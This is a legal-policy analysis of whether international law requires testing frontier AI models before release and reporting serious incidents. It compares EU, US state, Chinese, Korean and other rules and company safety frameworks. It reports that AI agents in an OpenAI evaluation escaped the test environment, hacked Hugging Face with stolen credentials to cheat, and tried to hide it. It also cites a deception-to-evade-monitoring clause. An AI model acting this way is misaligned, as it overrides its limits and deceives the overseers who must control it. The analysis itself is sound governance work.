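China requires tests before release, but mainly for other risks. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 15, 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service can shape public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, can delay a public launch by not accepting the filing, so the system is closer to prior approval than anything in Europe or the United States.

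A technical document that Chinese standards officials issued in 2024 lists 31 risks that these assessments look for, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and infringement of other people's rights. Providers must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of sampled answers must be acceptable. They must also test whether the model refuses questions that it should refuse. A model could pass these tests and still be very good at finding ways into computer networks. The 2023 Measures don't use a computing threshold, so the figure of 10²⁶ that the GCSP commentary gives for China doesn't determine when an assessment is required.

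Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, covers catastrophic risks, including loss of control and misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. However, it is guidance and creates no legal duty to test. The filing rules are legally binding but do not cover these risks, so describing the two together as "mandatory testing for catastrophic risk" would be inaccurate.

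South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, is closer to the European rule. Article 32 requires operators of AI systems above a computing threshold, set by decree at 10²⁶ operations, to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and to report the results to the science ministry. A pre-release assessment would fit within that duty, although the Act doesn't prescribe adversarial testing as the EU does. The ministry can order a company to correct a violation but doesn't approve models in advance. The ministry announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines, so there is little enforcement to examine yet.

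### Japan, the United Kingdom, India and Brazil

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is binding law, but it does not require testing and sets no penalties for developers. It sets up a national strategy and expects businesses to cooperate with government policy. The United Kingdom has put far more effort into testing. Its AI Security Institute examines leading developers' models before release, by agreement with them. Soder and Prović note that the government delayed a planned frontier AI bill and that the Institute has no enforcement power, so it works as a technical partner to industry.

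India briefly told platforms to get government permission before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Its technology ministry issued that advisory on March 1, 2024, and two weeks later replaced it with one that dropped the permission requirement. The country's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 rely mostly on existing law and voluntary measures. A survey that listed only the first advisory would show almost the opposite of India's eventual position.

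In December 2024 Brazil's Senate passed Bill 2338, which would require developers of general-purpose AI to make a preliminary assessment of their systems' risks before launch. The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies. A vote in one chamber is an official act and can count as state practice, but it doesn't oblige any developer to test.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Binding and in force? | Models covered | What must be tested | Who tests | May the authorities refuse release? |
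|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Act binding since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026; signing the Code is voluntary | Normally above 10²⁵ operations | Systemic risks: weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Developer, usually with outside evaluators under the Code | No prior approval; the EU can have a model withdrawn |
| California S.B. 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Above 10²⁶; main duties above $500 million revenue | Catastrophic risks, by the developer's own method; summaries must be public | Developer | No |
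| New York RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | As in California | As in California | Developer | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding from January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | As in California | As in California | Developer; the auditor checks procedure only | Not on safety grounds |
| US executive order of June 2026 | In effect; participation voluntary | Models that the NSA's director designates | Nothing compulsory; the government assesses cyber capability | Federal agencies | Not under the order; export controls stopped two models |
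| CAISI agreements | In effect; voluntary | Models from participating developers | Nothing compulsory; CAISI examines cyber, biological and chemical risks | CAISI | No |
| China's 2023 Measures | Binding since August 2023 | Public services that can shape opinion or mobilise people | Mainly content | Provider, with official review | Yes, in effect |
| China's Governance Framework 2.0 | Published in 2025; not binding | AI in general | Nothing compulsory | Nobody specified | No |
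| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Binding since January 2026; grace period on fines | Above 10²⁶ operations | Risks throughout the system's life | Operator | No prior approval |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | Binding since 2025 | AI in general | Nothing | Nobody specified | No |
| UK arrangements | In effect; voluntary | Models that developers share | Nothing compulsory; the Institute tests for severe risks | AI Security Institute | No |
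| India's guidelines | Published in 2025; voluntary | AI in general | Nothing compulsory | Nobody specified | No |
| Brazil's Bill 2338 | A bill, which the Senate passed in 2024 | General-purpose AI, among other systems | Would require a preliminary risk assessment | Developer | No prior approval in the Senate's text |

### Counting the states that require a test

One candidate rule is that states must require the most capable models to be evaluated for catastrophic risks before release. The EU's law fits this rule, and South Korea's does too on a generous reading of its duty to assess risks. China requires tests before launch, but they mostly cover content. The United States and the United Kingdom test for catastrophic risks, but developers can refuse. Japan and India do not require such evaluations, and Brazil would do so under a proposed bill.

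The total can accurately be given as 28 of the 193 UN member states, if each EU member counts separately, or as two decisions to legislate, if the EU counts once.

The EU AI Act's testing duty covers 27 states, but that doesn't mean 27 governments independently concluded that testing should be compulsory. The Commission has exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, so France and Estonia, for example, don't run separate testing regimes that a researcher could compare. Member states also apply the Act because the EU treaties oblige them to, which weakens their compliance as evidence of customary international law, as treaty obligations did for the treaty parties in the *North Sea* cases. A careful survey would enter the Act once and note that it covers 27 states.

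The American laws need different treatment because California, New York and Illinois aren't states in the international sense. Their laws all contribute to the record of one country, and the federal government's position, which usually carries more weight, conflicts with theirs. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Executive Order 14365 set up a Justice Department task force in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws. Two months later, the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that a frontier AI bill there was "unfixable". According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate.

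The state laws still matter, because none of the federal moves against them was a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out, and California's is in force. A fair entry for the United States would record voluntary federal testing, mandatory publication in three states and an executive that has opposed state regulation. It would be wrong to count the three laws as three supporters of compulsory testing, since they come from one country and require publication rather than testing. Italy made a similar mistake in counting the American statute in *Jurisdictional Immunities*.

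Congress could change the entry, though perhaps not enough to support the candidate rule. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill with the same 10²⁶ threshold, would originally have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Representative Lori Trahan has proposed letting more protective state laws survive. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), she was still reworking the bill on December 1, 2026, and her Republican co-author hadn't agreed to the changes. If the final text focuses on those three subjects, it could extend the Californian template nationwide without adding a direct duty to test.

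Even the existing duties aren't very uniform. The computing threshold differs by a factor of ten between the EU and South Korea, so a model could fall under one law and not the other. The EU includes harmful manipulation, which the American state laws leave out, and the White House order deals only with cyber capability. Korean law refers to the whole life of a system, while the EU's preamble emphasises the time before market entry. A modestly worded rule could accommodate some of these differences, but not the difference between a duty to test and an invitation to test, because that determines whether there is any obligation at all.

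The United States and China are home to most leading developers, and neither has a national law that clearly requires tests for catastrophic capabilities before release. A rule about the most capable models can't be called representative while the United States, which has the most leading developers, keeps its national testing voluntary. This is true even though Europe has Mistral, a French developer, and a large market in which American companies want to sell.

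### The reasons governments give

Preambles, purpose clauses and ministers' speeches are the obvious places to look for opinio juris, but most of them give domestic reasons.

The EU bases its AI Act mainly on its power to harmonise the internal market. Recital 1 gives the Act's aims as a better-functioning market, trustworthy AI and protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. Recital 110 refers to "international approaches" for the kinds of risk they have identified, such as weapons and loss of control, but this does not show that the EU accepts a duty to other governments to test for those risks.

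The American justifications are just as domestic. The June 2026 order refers to an "America First cybersecurity effort" and to avoiding burdensome regulation. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said that Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but had been unwilling, according to the Daily Herald. The law's sponsor, in a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats, referred to safeguards against a preventable catastrophe. Neither statement mentions a duty to another country. South Korea's Act aims to protect its people's rights and dignity, improve their lives and make the country more competitive. China's Measures cite national security, the public interest and a list of Chinese statutes.

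Japan comes closest to an exception, because Article 13 of its AI Promotion Act requires the government to prepare guidelines in line with the purpose of international norms. This shows that the legislature wanted national policy to follow international norms, which most of the other laws don't show. But because the article concerns guidelines, and Japan was a leading sponsor of the G7's Hiroshima Process, which produced a voluntary code for advanced AI, "norms" here most likely means political expectations. The article also doesn't require the government to make developers test.

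The Illinois law also uses the word "international" when it requires a developer to describe how it incorporates "international standards" into its framework. These are technical standards for companies. An automated search for international language in AI laws would find this clause, and someone would have to read it to see that it concerns the developer's methods, not the state's obligations abroad.

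These texts provide almost no evidence that governments believe international law requires testing before release. Their silence doesn't prove that governments reject such a duty, because legislators rarely explain their views on customary international law. Section 3(c) of the American order concerns authority under domestic law, so it isn't a formal objection to an international rule either.

### How much parallel legislation can still prove

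Soder and Prović make the best case that the similarities between these laws are more than a coincidence. They see an "almost remarkable consensus" that governing the most capable models should include risk management, model evaluations, cybersecurity and outside scrutiny. In their view, the EU's Code was designed less to export European rules than to "formalise and add legal weight to emerging international norms". If they are right, governments and companies accepted a voluntary expectation before legislators began to make it binding. A customary rule could plausibly begin this way.

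The EU's rules also apply to foreign developers. An American or Chinese developer that puts a covered model on the European market must evaluate it, even if its own government doesn't require this. One strict law in a large market can therefore lead to tests of models that people use worldwide. The American government built a testing channel despite its stated dislike of AI regulation, which makes the practice stronger evidence of an emerging norm.

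The governments closest to frontier AI want to know what a model can do, preferably before its release, and some have spent money and political effort on finding out. Their example makes it easier to question a government that has no testing programme, which can less plausibly claim that testing is technically impossible or commercially ruinous.

But the argument is weaker if "norm" means a customary duty. CSET thinks the Code's safety chapter sets a minimum standard "far beyond current industry practices", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it simply records what companies already do. Both descriptions can hold if the consensus covers general principles and the Code adds the demanding parts. In that case, the states agree on the principles, but the binding detail is still mostly European.

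The EU's influence on foreign companies doesn't show that countries agree either. When OpenAI evaluates a model to satisfy European law, this shows that the EU can set conditions for access to its market, but not that the United States believes it has to impose the same conditions. European governments may reasonably count the evaluation as a safety success, but under customary law it is still the EU's practice.

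A government that dislikes regulation may still want an early look at tools that could break into its own networks, and the June order gives that kind of reason for the American testing channel. The order's framework is also voluntary, so the reasoning in *Right of Passage* counts against treating it as a duty.

Self-interest explains the similar laws about as well as an emerging legal duty would, especially since officials read each other's bills. *The Scotia* does not support inferring a duty here, because Illinois copied California without making any promise to another country. The parallel laws are good evidence that international law allows a country to require testing as a condition of access to its market, but not that it obliges a country to do so.

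## National rules and actual conduct on reporting serious incidents

The three American state laws let developers choose their own tests but are stricter about reporting. Each sets a deadline for telling the authorities about a "critical safety incident" and fines large developers that fail to report. The EU's Code of Practice also sets deadlines. Incident reporting therefore looks like a better candidate for a shared rule than testing, although the laws define reportable incidents differently.

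### The clauses compared

S.B. 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights, if it results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

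Only the deception clause can apply before anyone has suffered harm. The New York State Senate's (2026) text of RAISE and the Illinois General Assembly's bill use the same list. The EU Code sets a separate reporting deadline for each type of harm, and METR's guide sets out these deadlines.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The four kinds of critical safety incident | As in California | As in California | Infrastructure disruption; serious cybersecurity breach; death; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
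| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, in the order above |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | AI Office |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | The AI Act's confidentiality rules |
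| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York | 3 percent of worldwide turnover, under the Act |

The deadlines also start at different moments. California's runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. In New York, the 72 hours can also run from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois uses reasonable belief alone. A developer that strongly suspects an incident but hasn't finished investigating would have to report in New York and Illinois, but could argue in California that it hadn't yet discovered one.

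Under California's statute and the Illinois bill, every developer above the computing threshold must report serious incidents, but only large developers face the fines set out for failing to do so. The same is true of a later bill in the New York State Senate that repeats the penalty clause of RAISE.

The Code requires more detailed reports than California does. California requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. According to METR, reports under the Code must include a root cause analysis, the chain of events and any corrective measures. If the problem continues, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A regulator in another country could therefore learn much more from a European report than from one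 that meets only California's minimum.

The EU AI Act has two rules on serious incidents that are easy to confuse: Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, and Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents applies only to Article 73, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*. The Commission published a reporting template for the general-purpose models on November 4, 2025. Digital Policy Alert files this template under "testing requirement", so a researcher who searched its database by category could count a reporting form as evidence of testing.

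New York's legislative findings repeat California's almost word for word, including the claim that the state "is leading the world" in AI innovation. Both legislatures say authorities need prompt reports to learn of risks to public safety, and neither mentions a duty to another country, so these clauses are no better evidence of opinio juris than the testing provisions.

### China and South Korea

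China has a fast reporting rule, but it covers cybersecurity in general. Under its national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 1, 2025, a company that operates a network must report any incident above the lowest of four grades of severity. Operators of critical infrastructure must report within one hour. Most other companies must tell the provincial internet regulator within four hours. The measures cover harm to networks, systems and data, so they wouldn't apply if a model helped someone make a pathogen while the developer's servers kept working normally.

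China's 2023 Measures on generative AI separately require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Like the tests China requires before launch, this duty mainly concerns the content a service produces for the public.

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires operators of models above its computing threshold to set up a system to monitor and respond to AI safety incidents, and to submit the results to the science ministry. But the Act sets no deadline for reporting an individual incident. The older Network Act does set a deadline, requiring online service providers to report hacking within 24 hours.

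China and South Korea both require companies to report incidents, but it would be a mistake to count them among the states that require reports of frontier AI failures.

### A theft of model weights

Suppose an intruder copies the weights of a frontier model from a developer's servers. The developer discovers the theft, and nobody has been hurt.

In California, the developer doesn't have to report the theft under S.B. 53, because it hasn't resulted in death or bodily injury. The same is true in New York and Illinois. The 24-hour rule doesn't apply either, since it covers critical safety incidents that pose an imminent danger, and this theft isn't yet a critical safety incident. Read literally, the laws would require no report even if the developer knew that a terrorist group had the weights and was about to use them.

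S.B. 53 defines "critical safety incident" twice, which has caused some confusion about this clause. The narrower definition governs a developer's duty to report, and an analysis by the California State Assembly quotes it. The definition in the whistleblower provisions also covers theft that results in damage to or loss of property. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) quotes this broader definition in its discussion of reporting.

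In the EU, a developer that has signed the Code must report the theft to the AI Office by Saturday, because the Code sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights. Meta hasn't signed, so its duty is less clear. Gomez and colleagues read the Act's own definition of a serious incident as requiring harm in nearly every case, so a company outside the Code could argue that theft alone doesn't qualify. The clearest duty to report stolen weights therefore applies only to companies that choose to sign the Code.

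A Chinese developer would probably have to tell its provincial regulator by Monday afternoon, if the loss was large enough to put the incident above the lowest grade. A Korean developer would have until Tuesday morning to report, because the incident involved hacking into its servers. That Korean rule covers hacking, so it might not apply if an employee had carried the weights out on a drive.

The same theft of model weights must be reported within hours in China, a day in South Korea and five days under the EU Code, while the three American state laws don't require it to be reported at all. Of these regimes, only the Code treats the theft as a matter of AI safety. The gap in the state laws is serious for any claim about frontier AI, since most of the weights worth stealing belong to American companies.

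### Deadlines, triggers and uniformity

Different deadlines don't by themselves prevent a common rule from emerging. A developer that reports within 72 hours has also met a 15-day limit, so both laws are consistent with a duty to report promptly. The problem from the *Fisheries* case arises only if the supposed rule specifies a number of hours or days.

Speed matters more if the rule is meant to warn people while they can still act. A report after 15 days can help investigators learn from an accident, but it will rarely help another country contain one. For urgent incidents, the laws differ less than their standard deadlines suggest. The American states all shorten the deadline to 24 hours when life is in imminent danger, and the Code allows two days for reporting serious disruption to critical infrastructure.

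Differences in what triggers a report are a bigger obstacle to a common rule, because a law requires nothing when an incident falls outside it. Weight theft is one example, and deaths are another. A signatory to the Code must report a death within ten days, while California requires a report only if the death followed from stolen or altered weights, from loss of control, or from a catastrophe on the scale the statute defines. All four texts cover deaths from loss of control. That would support a narrow rule on reporting such deaths, backed by the EU and state legislatures in one country, but not a rule on reporting "serious incidents", the phrase policy reports tend to use.

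Experts also disagree about what should trigger a report. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a December 2025 meeting in London of 36 experts from 12 countries. Some definitions they discussed cover only proven harm, while others include near misses and hazards. Some exclude deliberate misuse of a system that works as intended. Most participants wanted common international practices, but others doubted that countries with different risk tolerances and institutions would adopt them. The report recommends enabling national systems to exchange information without making them identical, which seems the more realistic aim.

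### From company reports to notices between states

None of these duties requires one government to warn another. California and Illinois allow officials to pass a company's report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies. New York allows its office, at its discretion, to share reports with "other governmental entities", which might include a foreign regulator.

The EU comes closest to notice between states, because a report to the AI Office reaches an authority that acts for 27 countries. But a company sends that report, under EU law. The most relevant practice for notices from one state to another is the channel that the United States and China announced after President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026.

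The United States announced the incident channel and a regular dialogue with China on September 25, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The next exchange was due by November. Soumya Awasthi, of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, wrote in the Hindustan Times that the dialogue centres on a hotline for incidents and that the two governments agreed on no shared rules. Trump opposed any "globalist" approach to AI, while Xi spoke of jointly preventing misuse but proposed no common framework.

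The channel is still important because it shows that the two states with the most leading developers have publicly accepted that an AI incident in one country may concern the other. That is better evidence of a political expectation than domestic reporting laws, even if many states pass them. But the channel only allows a government to send a warning. A duty to warn would need something more, such as an agreed list of incidents that require a call. States created such a duty for nuclear accidents in a 1986 treaty.

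A particular custom between the two countries could also develop from the channel, since the International Court of Justice accepted in *Right of Passage* that two states are enough. Secrecy would be less of an obstacle than for general custom, because only Washington and Beijing would need to know about the calls. Each would still have to accept that it owed the other a warning. If one government complained that the other had stayed silent during an incident, and the other apologised or claimed an exception, that exchange would be stronger evidence of a legal duty than years of routine calls.

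Awasthi wants India to press for a wider reporting arrangement that would give early warning to countries with exposed infrastructure. Her proposal makes sense because these countries are not part of the bilateral channel. It also implies that governments have not yet created a general duty to warn.

### When an incident should go beyond one country

Even governments that wanted to warn each other would have to decide which incidents to report. Gomez and colleagues proposed eight criteria for this in 2026. The criteria form a sequence of questions that sorts incidents into three classes: "escalate" if an incident needs international coordination, "alert" if other countries should hear about it, and "discard" if it needs no international response.

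The first questions in the sequence are whether AI was a cause and whether existing rules exclude the field, as they often do for military uses. The assessor then escalates three kinds of incident without further questions, even if nobody has confirmed any harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and loss of control by the developer. For other incidents, the assessor groups the incident with any earlier ones that share its root cause, then rates the harm on a five-level scale. Harm in the top two levels leads to escalation if containing it requires several countries. Later questions cover irreversible effects across borders and near misses, which can lead to an alert.

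The argument for requiring reports before harm occurs is that developers often can't see what a dangerous incident leads to. A company can tell that someone has copied its model weights, for example, but not what the thief does with them in another country. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, warn that reports that wait for confirmed harm may arrive too late for anyone to intervene. The International Health Regulations offer a precedent, as they require governments to notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox.

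Gomez, Harré and colleagues tried the criteria on ten documented incidents. Five would be escalated, two would prompt an alert and three would get no international response. An espionage campaign in which a group linked to China used Anthropic's Claude Code went straight to escalation. An alleged plot to use the poison ricin in India was excluded at the first question because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. That exclusion is awkward because a government may have to decide whether to warn others before it knows how the plotters learned their methods.

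The paper acknowledges that ten cases are few and that other assessors might have judged them differently. It also found that companies usually hold the information needed to apply the criteria but have the least incentive to report. Changing the threshold cannot solve this problem if developers don't disclose what they know.

The proposal is weak evidence of a norm, because researchers wrote it and no state has to follow it. They chose criteria that recur across several existing frameworks, including those for health, finance and aviation, so the overlap shows what other industries do. The paper found that no binding AI framework requires reports of near misses, and that the EU Act and S.B. 53 usually require reports only after harm has occurred.

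### How the Hugging Face breach came to light

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without any person ordering the attack. The agents were taking a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Awasthi, they escaped the test environment, used stolen credentials and unknown software flaws, and attacked the company to cheat on the evaluation. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

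OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and press coverage place the attack on July 11–13. Hugging Face detected it, went to law enforcement and disclosed the breach publicly on July 16. OpenAI did not find until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, and it made this finding public before the end of the month. So for the first week, the company with reporting duties under AI law did not know that they might apply, even though the victim knew about the break-in.

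Awasthi argues that no rule required the companies to disclose the breach, so it came to light only because they were willing and able to report it. That is fair about public disclosure, but OpenAI may still have had to report the breach to the authorities. S.B. 53 was already in force, and many of the agents had tried to hide what they had done. If the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, and if this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, the law's deception clause required a report to California within 15 days, or by August 4 counting from July 20. OpenAI could reply that the agents were in an evaluation, but the clause's exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and this one tested hacking.

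Whether OpenAI had to report under European rules is less clear. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, which would have fallen on July 25. But on Huijts's reading, the Act generally doesn't cover testing before a model goes on the market, so the answer depends partly on which models OpenAI was running. The 72-hour reporting rules in New York and Illinois hadn't yet taken effect.

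Outsiders can't easily check whether a company has met these duties, because the reports are confidential. California must publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents each year from January 1, 2027. New York must do the same from 2028, and Illinois by January 2029. Until then, researchers can compare the wording of the American laws but have little official information on how they work in practice. Members of Congress have introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of advanced systems to report incidents, preserve forensic records and keep the ability to shut their systems down.

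### What a protest would show

A government that believed in an international duty to notify could show it by accusing another government of breaking that duty. The Hugging Face breach gave governments little reason to do so. Both companies have their headquarters in the United States, so the American government had no obviously injured state to warn, unless customers abroad were in danger. Other governments' silence after such an incident is therefore weak evidence for or against a belief in the duty, for the same reason that Brazil's silence about a Korean statute is.

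A fairer test would be a case in which an American developer's agents had broken into another government's systems. To support a duty to notify, that government would have to say that the United States knew, or should have known, about the intrusion and owed it a warning under international law. Complaining about the intrusion, asking the company for an explanation or tightening its own security would not imply such a duty. The American response would matter just as much. Saying that it had given warning as soon as it could would lend the duty some support, but denying any obligation to warn would count heavily against it, because the United States has the most leading developers.

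If a government in that position knew the facts, had time to respond and still made no such accusation, that would be some evidence that it believed no duty existed. But it could have other reasons. An ally may prefer to complain in private, and a government may avoid asserting a duty it would have to honour when its own companies fail.

Anthropic said that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, and Beijing rejected the attribution. The dispute was about who had carried out the attack, not whether the state where the developer is based must warn the countries under attack.

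Governments may also hesitate to send a notice because it could look like a confession. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, notes that under the European Commission's guidance, a company does not admit wrongdoing by reporting a serious incident. A similar assurance between states would make warnings easier to send, and the United States and China could add one to their channel with little difficulty.

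## Company safety frameworks as evidence

Anthropic published the first company safety framework in September 2023, about two years before California passed S.B. 53. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund count eleven other developers that have since adopted similar documents. Authors who see a norm of testing before release often cite these frameworks alongside national laws.

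A framework can help in assessing what a state has done, but unlike a law, it isn't state practice. Suppose a developer reports that it delayed a release because government evaluators found a dangerous capability. The delay is the company's conduct, but the report is evidence that the government tests models and that at least one developer acts on the results. An analyst using a framework as evidence of custom therefore has to find what a state did with it.

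### How a state can give a framework legal weight

Company frameworks enter state practice most directly when a legislature copies their content. Williams and Freund describe these frameworks as a foundation for S.B. 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. S.B. 53, for example, requires a large developer to describe its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards and its use of outside assessors, which several companies already covered voluntarily. Once the law has passed, the statute is the state practice, and the older company documents explain where its content came from. A survey that counts S.B. 53 and the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google separately has counted much the same idea four times.

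All three American state laws also give a large developer's voluntary promises domestic legal force because, as METR notes, they provide for fines when the developer breaks its own framework. But California's rule is that developers must do what they said they would do. If one company promises to test for biological risks before every release and another promises only to consider testing, the state holds them to different standards.

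It may also be hard to tell when a company has broken its framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation under S.B. 53. A developer that has promised to act "as appropriate" has a lot of discretion over what it does.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains that the company handles the requirements of laws such as S.B. 53 in separate compliance documents. Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework for that purpose. Anyone who cites the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a set of promises that California enforces could therefore be citing the wrong text.

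The EU's Code of Practice goes further because it sets some of the framework's content. A signatory must write a framework, share it with the AI Office and implement it. The framework must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and the signatory may go ahead with a model only if it determines that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The company still decides whether they are, but under rules that a public authority supervises. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve company frameworks, reproduces the relevant passages of the Code. The Code remains a single instance of practice by the EU, however many companies sign it.

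Finally, a company may act on a state's behalf. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026 because of the Commerce Department's order, the order was the American practice, and the withdrawal was evidence that the order had worked. It is harder to judge whether a company acted for a state when no order has been published.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory and G42

Some authors cite the frameworks of Shanghai AI Laboratory and G42 as if they were those of China and the United Arab Emirates. The International Law Commission wrote its 2001 articles on state responsibility to settle when a state must answer for a wrongful act, but they also help to separate a state's conduct from a company's, so they offer a way to test this attribution.

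Under these articles, a company's conduct counts as the state's if the company is using governmental powers the law has given it, if the state instructed, directed or controlled that particular conduct, or if the state acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own. Ownership isn't enough, since the Commission's commentary normally treats a state-owned company as separate from the state. In *Nicaragua*, the United States had financed, trained and equipped the rebels, but the International Court of Justice declined to attribute their abuses to it without proof that it had effective control of the operations in question.

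Shanghai AI Laboratory is a government-backed research institute, and G42 is an Abu Dhabi technology company with close ties to the UAE's leadership. These connections make state influence on their frameworks plausible, but they don't show that either government ordered the framework, approved it or presented it as national policy. An analyst would need evidence of at least one of those acts to attribute a framework to the state.

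The passages of G42's framework that METR quotes read like ordinary company policy. They list capabilities that "G42 will monitor for" and require the company to pause a model's development if it can't reach the necessary level of security. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists G42 among its industry reviewers, with Anthropic and Microsoft, and separately lists the UAE among the countries that nominated expert advisers. This is a small sign that the company and the state take part in AI governance separately, although an acknowledgements page isn't enough to settle a question of attribution.

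China's government, at least, has set out its position in official texts, the 2023 Measures and the AI Safety Governance Framework, so nobody needs to infer it from a laboratory's document.

Even if a laboratory's testing of its own models could be attributed to the state, it would show that the state is careful as a developer, but not that the state requires private developers to test theirs.

### What the companies have promised

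At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) describes these as commitments to evaluate models for severe risks and put the necessary safeguards in place. Only three of the sixteen, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had already released detailed policies. Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty.

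By December 2025, METR had found published frameworks from twelve companies. At least eight of the twenty signatories were therefore missing from its list a year and a half after the summit. Still, growth from three frameworks to twelve is a real change in the industry, and the documents have a good deal in common:

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
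| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds that trigger new safeguards | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Evaluations designed to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

The companies agree most on the broadest elements and less on those a testing rule would depend on. Three of the twelve don't specify when or how often they will evaluate a model. Five don't commit to testing in a way that avoids underestimating a model's capabilities, so they could run a weak test and report that the model had passed.

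Companies in some rows of the table also agree much less than the totals suggest. METR counts Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the nine companies with conditions for halting deployment. Meta will not release a model that reaches its "high" risk threshold. OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. xAI accepts a model that answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and is dishonest less than half the time on the MASK benchmark. All three companies belong in the same row, but nobody could derive a common standard for release from their policies.

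The companies don't all test for the same dangers either. Eleven of the twelve mention biological weapons or a closely related threat. Cohere, the exception, concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory results and insecure code. G42 tracks only biological and cyber threats, while Google DeepMind also covers manipulation and models that work against their developers' intentions.

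The frameworks cover incident reporting much less than testing, and none of METR's nine elements is a duty to notify an authority. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, a memo from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, found that Microsoft uses its internal reporting channels for serious incidents and that Anthropic refers to incident procedures in its security standard. A government would learn of an internal report only if someone passed it on. Laws on incident reporting therefore can't have drawn much from these frameworks.

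The Oxford memo compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk-management standards, mainly ISO 31000 and its AI counterpart, ISO/IEC 23894. It covers those five companies because they are among the most established, so it can't show what smaller developers do. It finds that the frameworks share a high-level structure and contain useful features that the standards lack, such as capability thresholds and external testing. But the companies often leave out basic information, such as how they define risk, why they chose a particular threshold, and how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. Without that last explanation, two companies' "high" thresholds can refer to different levels of danger.

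Stelling and colleagues, of the French nonprofit SaferAI, graded all twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. They gave a quotation and a reason for each of their 780 judgments. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

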